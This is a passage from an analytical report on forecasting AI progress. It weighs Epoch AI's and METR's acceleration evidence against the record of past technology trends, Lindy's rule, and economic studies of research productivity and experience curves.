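Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most systematic held-out test so far. It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and two indices built from mathematics benchmarks and from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. On all four, a straight line means a constant pace, which for METR's horizon is exponential growth.

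Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Two others allowed a break, one at a date the software chose and the other between reasoning models and the rest. The remaining five bent upwards, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reached infinity at a finite date.

Epoch scored the curves by imitating a forecaster who updates with each release. For the capabilities index, it first fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from later models' scores. It then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out, a method called expanding-window testing. Epoch measured the errors for predictions several different lengths of time ahead, and chose six months as the main one in advance so that it could not pick the one with the neatest result.

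The single straight line lost on three of the four measures. The pair of separate lines predicted best overall. In that fit, reasoning models start with a jump and then improve two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch tested the ranking by dropping observations in turn and keeping every curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of the reruns. Several of the upward-bending curves remained, so the test supports acceleration but doesn't give a precise growth rate.

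WeirdML showed no acceleration, and the single line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies haven't trained them for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real change. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training by trial and reward works well. Acceleration there may not extend to work that is harder to check.

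We have two reservations about treating this result as evidence against Ge and colleagues. First, none of the eight curves has a ceiling, so a levelling-off could show up only as a flatter second line. Second, Epoch fitted the curves without the later data but already knew that data when it chose which curves to test. The winning curve needs a category, reasoning models, that nobody would have thought to include in early 2024. The two studies give nearly the same account of progress up to 2026. Both attribute the recent surge to reasoning models, but they disagree about whether to extend it as a straight line or an S-curve.

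Evidence of a further speed-up arrived in November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that, on Anthropic's own index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone could still be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace, a reading that only the unreleased models rule out. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

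### Setting up a fair test

Before scoring two curves, it is worth working out when they will disagree by more than the measurement error. For two exponentials with doubling times T1 and T2, where T1 is the longer, the forecasts differ by a factor of two after

T1·T2/(T1 − T2)

Two exponential curves that start at the same point, with doubling times of seven and four months, take a little over nine months to differ by a factor of two. With doubling times of 131 and 89 days, they also take about nine months. Given METR's margins of error, picking the right curve after one quarter would mostly be luck.

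The candidate curves should include one with a constant pace, a faster one and one that levels off, because the test can't identify a pattern that none of the candidates describes. The analyst should fit them all to the same data with the same kind of error, and choose between error in levels and error in logarithms based on the noise in the measurements. If the measuring method changes halfway, the analyst can re-measure the old models or compare ratios between models measured the same way, as we did with GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

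A test of a forecast should hold back the latest data, but other predictions need different tests. In March 2026, METR tested how well each success curve predicts a model's results on unfamiliar tasks, so it held back whole families of similar tasks. Holding back single tasks would have left near-copies in the fitting data. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best. Giving each model its own slope fit the known tasks more closely but predicted the unseen ones worse. By our arithmetic from METR's figures, the shared slope would put Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over 8 hours instead of 12.

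Epoch's results support forecasts about six months ahead, but a curve that predicts best at that range can still predict very badly five years ahead. Forecasting 2030 from 2026 would require curves tested four years ahead, and METR's series, which starts with GPT-2 in February 2019, is too short for more than a few such tests.

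## How long past trends lasted, and how forecasters erred

Many older technologies have decades of records, enough to show how long-range forecasts turned out. Some forecasters extended a trend that was about to flatten, while others predicted a limit that the trend then passed.

### Trends that ran out

The official speed record for aircraft rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, when propeller aircraft were close to their limit. Jet engines took it from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,332 km/h in 1965. The American SR-71 spy plane raised it by 6% in 1976 to 3,530 km/h, which is still the record fifty years later.

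In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay about forecasts of AI progress, Scott Alexander counts three or four generations of engine in this history. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits and a better one took over. Forecasters call this pattern stacked S-curves, because each type of engine follows its own S-curve. The speed record keeps climbing as long as a new type arrives before the old one flattens. The last type reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and according to Alexander there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

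We think aircraft speed records stalled more from lack of demand than from the limits of engines. In 1967 the X-15 rocket plane flew at 7,274 km/h, but it didn't qualify for the record because it had been dropped from a bomber. Engineers knew how to fly faster, but few customers needed a crewed aircraft that fast once satellites could take reconnaissance photographs.

Rapid growth in processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, ended more abruptly. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 66 MHz in 1993 to 3.06 GHz in late 2002, doubling about every 21 months. The semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap projected about 11.5 GHz by 2010. Intel reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004, a month after cancelling a planned 4 GHz version. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip had a peak speed of 6.2 GHz.

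Heat ended the rise in clock speeds. For decades, smaller transistors had also run at lower voltages, so a faster clock did not make the chip much hotter. By the early 2000s, so much current leaked through the transistors that designers could hardly lower the voltage any further. Transistor counts kept rising, sustained by a growing research effort, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. A forecaster who charted only transistor counts would have seen no break in 2004, when the rise in clock speeds stopped almost at once after more than thirty years.

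### Ceilings announced too early

For many years, each edition of the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that new solar installations would soon level off. Alexander reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra in which successive projections are nearly flat while actual installations keep climbing. The central scenario in the 2010 edition had total solar capacity reaching 180 gigawatts in 2024, but the world passed that figure around the start of 2015.

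The agency says its scenarios show the consequences of announced policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of any one edition, but governments kept announcing new policies, and panel prices kept falling. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, to 82 cents in 2013. Lower prices increased sales, and manufacturers found ways to cut costs as they made more panels. Installations would have levelled off only if something had interrupted this cycle. Alexander adds that the United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, while they kept falling at the same pace.

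Oil forecasters had a better reason to expect a ceiling, since oil is finite. Sandberg and colleagues recount the geologist M. King Hubbert's 1956 prediction that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades. Then horizontal wells and hydraulic fracturing allowed companies to extract oil from shale, and production passed its old peak in 2018. World production kept growing well after 2000, despite repeated claims that the peak was imminent.

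Hubbert took his ceiling from independent evidence, his estimate of the total oil that companies could recover. But the recoverable amount depends on the price of oil and on drilling methods, so it grew as prices rose and methods improved.

The best-known early logistic forecast took much longer to fail. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve levelled off at 197 million people and had its inflection point in 1914, only six years before they published.

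| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 |

For thirty years the curve stayed within 4% of the census, closer than almost any other forecast in this report. Some of that accuracy was luck, because Congress restricted immigration in the 1920s and people had fewer children during the Depression, so growth slowed for reasons unrelated to the country filling up. The curve stopped matching the census after the baby boom began. The population passed the maximum the curve had predicted by 1967, and after more immigration it stood at 331 million in 2020.

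### Life expectancy, where both sides have been wrong

In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not rise above 64.75 years. Women in New Zealand had already passed that limit, though he didn't have their figures. Oeppen and Vaupel collected such limits in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) and found that populations had exceeded them, on average, five years after publication.

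"Broken Limits to Life Expectancy" compared proposed limits with the actual trend. The highest life expectancy of women in any country had risen in a nearly straight line since 1840, by about 2.4 years per decade, from 45 years in Sweden to about 85 in Japan. If that continued, the paper projected, the record would reach 100 in about six decades.

Record life expectancy has not kept rising at that pace. Japanese women, who have usually held the record since the 1980s, went from 84.6 years in 2000 to 87.5 in 2019, a gain of 2.9 years. The earlier trend would have added 4.6. Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains in the longest-lived populations had been slowing since 1990. The long trend combined several S-curves. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics mostly saved children and young adults, who each gained decades of life, and better treatment of heart disease then extended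 the lives of older people. Once nearly everyone survives to 65, preventing a death adds far fewer years.

A reader in 2002 who had learned from Dublin's mistake to ignore every ceiling on life expectancy would have made the opposite mistake, with 160 years of data in support. The trend depended on which deaths were still left to prevent, so the reader could not have foreseen the slowdown from the length of the record.

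### What larger samples show

Writers choose these cases because they are striking, and leave out forecasters who correctly expected a slight slowdown. We can therefore learn very little about which mistake is more common by counting the examples on either side. We need studies that apply the same test to many technologies.

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets. They found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and that rival technologies could overtake each other several times. This contradicted the textbook view that each new technology follows a single S-curve and overtakes the old one once. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, then improved so much after almost 20 years that it regained the lead. An S-curve fitted during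 the stagnation would have shown a convincing ceiling, which the technology later exceeded.

A follow-up study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), tested forecasts for 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, batteries and computer memory. The researchers held back the last five years of each series, 2005 to 2009, and used several models to predict the best performance on the market in those years. The table gives the median error when the models used only past performance. The last column converts that error from logarithms into the factor by which a typical prediction missed.

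| Model | Median error (natural logarithm) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | a factor of 1.57 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Bass S-curve, from marketing | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Step and Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |

Forecasts that assumed no change were more accurate than those from the exponential or any of the three S-curves. The best model, Step and Wait, predicts a jump of typical size after a wait of typical length, both estimated partly from other technologies. The average predicted wait was almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs and 15 months for magnetic storage.

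This is a poor result for smooth curves, but it doesn't mean that forecasters should predict no progress. A technology that improves once a decade will often show no change over five years, but a forecast of "no change" over twenty years would miss every jump. All the predictions also covered the same five years, and the models might have ranked differently in another period. The exponential improved to 0.30, level with the logistic, when the researchers added information such as the number of competing technologies. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies that extrapolate trends, also note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as superior.

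### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

Farmer and Lafond ran a much larger test, using costs instead of performance. They picked a past date, took a technology's six most recent yearly costs as of that date, and extended the average yearly change for up to 20 years. They repeated this for every possible starting date and 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

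They treat cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. A bad year raises all later costs, so the forecast has to start from the latest value and not from a line drawn through the whole series. If the analyst estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

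τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from not knowing the drift exactly, which adds the same error every year. For a forecast much shorter than the record, the first term dominates and the typical error grows with the square root of the forecast length τ, so forecasting four times as far ahead doubles the error. When the forecast is as long as the record, the two terms are equal. Beyond that, the error grows nearly in proportion to τ. These errors are measured in logarithms.

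The actual errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond got a good match after allowing good and bad years to come in runs. The next table applies their adjusted formula to solar panels, using their estimates from 33 years of price changes.

| Years ahead | Central forecast (share of the 2013 price) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
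| 1 | 90% | 67% to 123% |
| 5 | 61% | 24% to 156% |
| 10 | 37% | 9% to 158% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% to 136% |

Solar panel prices had one of the steadiest long-run declines of any energy technology, yet the ten-year forecast range runs from an elevenfold fall to a 50% rise. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

They found that extrapolation works better than the famous failures suggest. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, progress showed no significant tendency to be faster or slower than expected. Further ahead, it was slightly slower than expected, though few of their series were long enough to test this. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless.

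However, the sample probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. The sample also contains nothing as fast as METR's time horizon, which has more than tripled each year. Its fastest series is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a little over half each year. Technologies that improved faster also tended to have larger random shocks.

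An experience curve measures progress against production instead of the calendar, with cost falling by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts made with experience curves to forecasts based on time. It found that the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is only weak confirmation of a forecast.

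### Lindy's rule and the age of the AI trend

Alexander criticizes a common response to charts of AI progress, that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. He accepts that this is true but argues that it doesn't help predict when the curve will bend. Besides solar power and birth rates, he cites the failed logistic fit to METR's time horizons as a case where someone assumed the bend was happening at the time of the analysis.

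If we don't understand what drives a trend, he proposes Lindy's law as the default, which says that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has lasted already. He asks us to imagine walking past a geyser whose sign says that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be an astonishing coincidence. If the sign said ten minutes ago, we would expect to see one soon. As a formula, a trend of age t has a chance of

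t/(t + s)

of lasting at least s more years. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts another two years is then 7/9, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to seven years in which the trend has not ended, gives almost the same answer, 20%.

The 22% figure treats "on average" as the median. In the formula above, the median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, states the law in terms of the mean. If the mean remaining life equals the present age, the chance of surviving any given period is the square of the chance under the formula above. The AI trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is just under three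 years instead of seven.

The starting date matters even more. This table uses Alexander's version of the rule and counts each trend's age in late 2026.

| Trend dated from | Age (years) | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| The start of AI research in 1956 | 70 | 3% |
| Alexander's "scaling era", 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| The acceleration of spring 2024 | 2.6 | 43% |
| The speed-up in Anthropic's models, October 2025 | 1.1 | 65% |

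Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours one of the later dates. Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's horizons both suggest that the pace changed in 2024. He could reply that the broader trend never ended, because AI was improving exponentially before and after, but then the rule would only cover whether AI keeps improving exponentially at some rate. That is of little use to someone who needs to know whether horizons will double every four months or every seven. The 43% also includes the chance that the trend ends by speeding up, as it did in 2024, so it is not the chance of a slowdown alone.

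The rule also depends on measuring age in years. Suppose we measure it by the total compute spent on AI so far, and that this total grows fourfold each year. In two years it will be sixteen times as large, and the same formula gives the trend a 94% chance of ending by then. We don't believe that number, for the same reason we didn't believe the 75% that Laplace's rule gave when we counted in effort. But someone who knows nothing about the process has no reason to prefer years to compute.

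### Caves's objection

The formula predates its use for AI. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts how the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was an even chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. He therefore expected the Wall to last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

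Caves, a physicist, applies Gott's rule to cases we understand. The rule gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. If a timer is set for 30 minutes and has been running for 20, the rule gives a two-thirds chance that at least ten minutes remain, though we know that exactly ten do.

Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the mistake is to apply a probability that holds for a trend of unknown age to one whose age is known. Clock speeds, for example, grew from Intel's first processor in 1971 until 2004. If somebody had asked at a random moment in those 33 years whether the trend would last as long again as it already had, the right answer would have been yes in the first half and no in the second, so a 50% chance was correct for a person who didn't know the date. But the random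 choice of moment was no help to a person in 2003 who knew that the trend was 32 years old. That person needed to know how long such trends usually last, and how many of those that reach 32 years go on to reach 64.

To predict how long something will last from its present age, we should start with our beliefs about its total duration, remove every duration shorter than that age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. This gives Gott's formula only if the chance of lasting at least T years is proportional to 1/T. Caves concludes that the formula is suitable only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale, which excludes human lives and timers.

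AI progress has several time scales, such as how long it takes to build a data centre and how many years companies can keep multiplying their spending. We therefore think the 22% figure should carry little weight. It is still useful against someone who is certain that the trend will end this year but gives no reason, and Alexander mostly uses it that way.

He wouldn't base a forecast on it either. He writes that the best method is to understand the process that generates the trend, as an epidemiologist does by studying how fast a disease spreads and how many people it can still infect. He asks anyone who expects AI to stop short of some worrying level to do the same, with explicit assumptions about data centres and algorithms, or to explain why they reject the default. He says the forecasters who have tried this think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years.

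The historical cases mostly support forecasting from causes rather than extrapolating trends. Three years before clock speeds stalled, Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that, if the trend continued, chips would soon give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. His warning was a better guide than the roadmap's projection of 11.5 GHz. But a causal forecast also needs an accurate estimate of the limit. Hubbert was right that oil is finite, but his date for the world peak was wrong because he underestimated how much oil companies would learn to extract.

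## Separating growth in output from growth in effort

A forecaster who wants to predict progress from its causes can start with effort, because companies and governments record their research spending. The forecaster can divide the rate of progress by the effort behind it to see whether the result is falling, or plot progress against the total effort invested instead of the date.

### Dividing progress by effort

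The rate of progress equals research productivity multiplied by effort. If a technology keeps improving by 10% a year while the number of people working on it doubles, research productivity has halved.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides growth in output by research effort for several industries and for the American economy as a whole. Its best-known result is that maintaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

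In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated the number of chip researchers from research spending. They added up the research spending of 41 chip companies and equipment makers, leaving out work unrelated to chips at conglomerates such as IBM. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. This measure also converts spending on equipment into people, and it gives less weight to weaker researchers if they earn less. Between 1971 and 2014 it grew by 6.8% a year, while the transistor count grew at a steady 35% (both rates compounded continuously). Research productivity, the growth rate of the transistor count divided by research effort, therefore halved about every ten years.

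The table gives their results for other fields.

| Field | Period | Rise in yearly effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
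| New drugs approved in the United States | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | fell 4.8-fold |
| Productivity of the American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |

Crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year throughout, so a chart of yields doesn't show that the research behind them multiplied. In the whole economy, research productivity fell mainly because research effort rose by a factor of 23, while slower growth contributed a factor of less than two. At the rate research productivity is falling, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same pace. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the publicly traded companies in the study, and Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found similar declines in company data from China and Germany.

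Research productivity can rise before it falls. Cancer research saved more years of life per trial in the mid-1980s than in 1975, but the figure then dropped from more than eight years per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. An early rise like this can make it look as if the same effort in a young field will keep producing larger gains.

### Jones's law

The economist Charles Jones, one of the four researchers behind these results, had proposed a formula in 1995 for how effort turns into progress:

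dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the level of technology, E is the effort in the current year, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further percentage gains become as A rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort within the same year adds to progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The research model behind Davidson's estimates for AI is the case with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − β.

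Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, θ·E^λ/A^β. This stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Writing g_A and g_E for the growth rates of technology and effort, that means β·g_A = λ·g_E, or

g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

In this steady state, technology grows exponentially because effort does. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares ways to estimate the ratio λ/β. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of output by that of effort, which gives about 5 for chips.

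Assuming that λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. By our arithmetic, each doubling of the transistor count makes further percentage growth 15% harder, while each doubling of the economy's productivity makes it more than ten times harder. Chips are therefore the field where returns diminish most slowly. Research productivity still fell faster there than in the economy as a whole because the industry went through so many doublings. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to pay for the extra researchers.

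The law also predicts what happens if effort stops growing and stays at its current level. Starting from the steady state, the growth rate t years later is

g_A/(1 + λ·g_E·t)

where g_E is how fast effort had been growing before. Growth falls to half its old rate after 1/(λ·g_E) years. With λ = 1, that is about 15 years for the chip industry. A laboratory that had been doubling its staff every year would see its growth rate halve after 17 months. Rapid growth in effort can therefore produce a rapid slowdown when it ends.

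Under the law, the transistor count grows more slowly but never reaches a ceiling. If the chip industry stopped adding researchers, the count would still be about 80 times higher after twenty years, compared with about 1,000 times if effort had kept growing. An analyst who fitted an S-curve to those twenty years would wrongly infer a ceiling.

### Disputes over what to count

These results depend on which effort the analyst counts. Weighting each chip company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors reduces the 18-fold rise to 8-fold. Counting only Intel's semiconductor research makes the rise 347-fold, mainly because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Erdil and colleagues warn that in new fields, a narrow count typically starts from a low base and grows much faster than a broad one.

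The choice of wage matters less. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able, so graduate incomes may understate how much the pay of equally able researchers has risen. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) tests two alternatives, adding 1% a year to wage growth or using national income per person instead. Either change reduces the 18-fold fall for chips to 11- or 12-fold. Allowing for duplicated work also reduces the fall, to about fourfold if λ is a half, which Bloom and colleagues would consider extreme. Every version shows a decline for chips, but we wouldn't rely on the factor of 18.

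Some research effort is never counted. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, but the improvement came from research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not work out which spending to include. Chips may also benefit from uncounted work in other branches of materials science. Bloom and colleagues argue that such outside help would raise measured research productivity, so it can't explain a fall. That is right unless the help declined over the period.

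A useful record of effort should at least predict progress better than a version of Jones's law in which effort has no influence (λ = 0). Erdil and colleagues find that, in practice, records of effort often don't. An analyst can still divide progress by effort where the record fails this test, but the claim that effort drives progress is then an assumption.

The choice of output measure matters just as much. Bloom and colleagues measure chip progress in percentages, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts as much as going from a billion to two billion. If we instead measured research productivity as the number of transistors added to a chip each year per researcher, it would have risen about 165,000-fold since 1971. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which is the right question for a forecaster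 extending an exponential trend.

Some economists object that research may be spreading over more and more products, while effort and research productivity for each product hold steady. The results for single crops and companies count against this. Conversely, every existing product might be getting harder to improve while new ones keep growth going. That is also unlikely, because research productivity has fallen in the economy as a whole, which includes new products. Bloom and colleagues accept, though, that finding new products might be as easy as ever if all the added effort went into existing ones.

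Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, accept that research spending has grown much faster than output but dispute that this is because ideas are getting harder to find. They matched American companies' patents to census records from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over the period. When a company spent 10% more on research, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% by the 2010s. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The growth that patents did not explain declined, so the cause of the slowdown may be something like regulation or weaker competition.

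Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since changes in the law can alter how many a company files. Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas may have become scarcer, but respond that if patents had become less valuable, the link between patents and growth should have weakened. We think their objection is serious for the results on companies and the whole economy, where many things besides research affect sales. It is much weaker for transistor counts. The objection also matters for forecasts, because if regulation is holding growth back, a change in the law could restore it without more researchers.

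### Plotting progress against total effort

The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published the original experience curve in 1936, for the cost of building aeroplanes. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) writes the rule in terms of performance, which can be speed, quality or the inverse of cost. With suitable units, it is

y = x^b

where y is performance and x is total production or total effort. If b is a half, performance doubles each time x quadruples.

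Suppose x grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = e^(gt). Substituting this into the formula gives

y = e^(bgt)

If performance follows an experience curve, rising as the power b of cumulative effort, and that effort grows exponentially at rate g, then performance grows exponentially at rate b·g. The systems scientist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. As long as effort grows at a steady rate, an experience curve and a time trend fit the same history equally well, however many years of data there are. Their forecasts differ only if the growth rate of effort changes.

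In the next table, total effort has been doubling every two years and b is 0.5, so performance has been doubling every four years. Both kinds of forecast start from a performance of 1 today.

| Years from today | Time trend | Experience curve if effort keeps growing | If yearly effort stays at today's level | If yearly effort drops to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
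| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

After effort stops growing, the two forecasts take nearly eight years to differ by a factor of two. An analyst could therefore keep trusting a time trend for several years after the growth in effort behind it has stopped.

Dividing by effort and plotting against total effort are closely related. Once total effort is large, the version of Jones's law that Davidson used is an experience curve, with research in place of production and b equal to 1/β. The estimates above imply that each doubling of total research effort multiplies the transistor count by about 32 but raises the economy's productivity by only about 23%.

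*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Sahal's result on the costs of 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. Total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. According to Sahal, the rate at which a technology's cost falls, divided by the rate at which its total production grows, should equal the exponent of its experience curve. The two numbers agreed closely.

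They then compared several rules in held-out tests. The experience curve did best, with the time trend close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules. The experience curve predicts cost from production, and the test supplied the actual production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* likewise found only a slight advantage for experience curves.

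A rule that combined production and time fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. We'd expect this if production and time rise together, because their effects are then hard to separate, and small chance variations in the data determine how much of the progress is attributed to each.

A rule based only on the current year's production did worse at short range. This suggests that total production contains information that yearly production lacks. The test would have been better if more of the technologies had gone through large falls in output, but few had.

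### Wartime production

Experience curves also don't show whether higher production lowers costs or lower costs raise production, since lower prices increase sales. Suppose making more of a product teaches its manufacturers nothing, and its cost falls by 5% a year for outside reasons. Each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%, and demand would grow by 5% a year even if the price stayed the same. Sales then grow by about 10% a year. Total production doubles every seven years, during which the cost falls by 29%. An analyst would find a very good experience curve and might recommend subsidies to increase production, but they would have no effect on cost.

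Separating the two requires a period when production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed for battle, largely regardless of price, and orders rose steeply before levelling off or collapsing. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and production peaked at 400 a month that September. By the following spring output had dropped sharply, but the hours of work per vehicle kept falling.

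The team used three datasets. The first gave the monthly hours of work per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second gave an early and a late cost for 523 products, and the third gave price indices for branches of the War Department. The team estimated the effect of experience, meaning total production, first alone and then alongside a steady trend over time.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience, ignoring time | The same, allowing for a time trend | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
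|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Leaving out the time trend exaggerated the effect of experience in all three sets. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress mattered about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. The estimate for contract prices is the weakest because the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant once the time trend was included.

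The equal split is only approximate. Nobody knew how much experience manufacturers had before the war, so the team estimated it for whole categories. American factories had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the team assumed that prior experience with each model equaled 20% of its wartime production. Other assumptions often increased the time trend's share, but only implausible starting figures raised it above about 70%. Factories were also mass-producing fixed designs, whereas most modern products change as they improve.

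The study also can't show why experience reduced costs. Workers may have learned from practice, but research may also have grown along with production, and the team had no monthly figures for research on each product. The time trend could reflect research in other industries that helped all manufacturers. If so, the trend would slow when that research slowed. We therefore don't take the results as evidence that half of all progress happens over time without effort.

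### Foster's S-curves

Richard Foster, a director at the consulting firm McKinsey, plotted his S-curves with effort on the horizontal axis in the 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He argued that the ceiling of the curve is a physical limit, and that a technology close to it improves very little however much a company spends. A company that tracks its returns to effort should be able to anticipate the flat part of the curve and move its money to a successor technology in time.

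Plotting progress against total effort instead of time helps separate growth in output from growth in effort. If a company loses interest in a technology and cuts its budget, progress flattens when plotted against time. On a plot against total effort, the points get closer together, but the curve need not flatten.

But a curve can flatten against effort without being near a ceiling. The curve with b equal to a half flattens from the start on an ordinary chart, because each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. It has no ceiling, and performance still grows exponentially over time if effort does. You can distinguish the two cases by plotting both axes on log scales, where an experience curve is a straight line and an S-curve bends towards its limit.

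The Harvard management scholar Clayton Christensen criticised Foster's advice in two 1992 papers on makers of computer disk drives. Components such as recording heads did follow S-curves, but their performance levelled off at different points for different companies. Some companies got far more performance out of an old component than competitors who had given up on it. Companies that switched early gained no clear advantage over those that kept improving what they had. Christensen concluded that a technology may stop improving because engineers expect it to and so stop working on it.

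Measuring effort partly answers this criticism, because it would show that the engineers had left. But it does not explain why some companies got further than others with the same effort, so a limit estimated from one company's curve may only be the limit of what its engineers could achieve.

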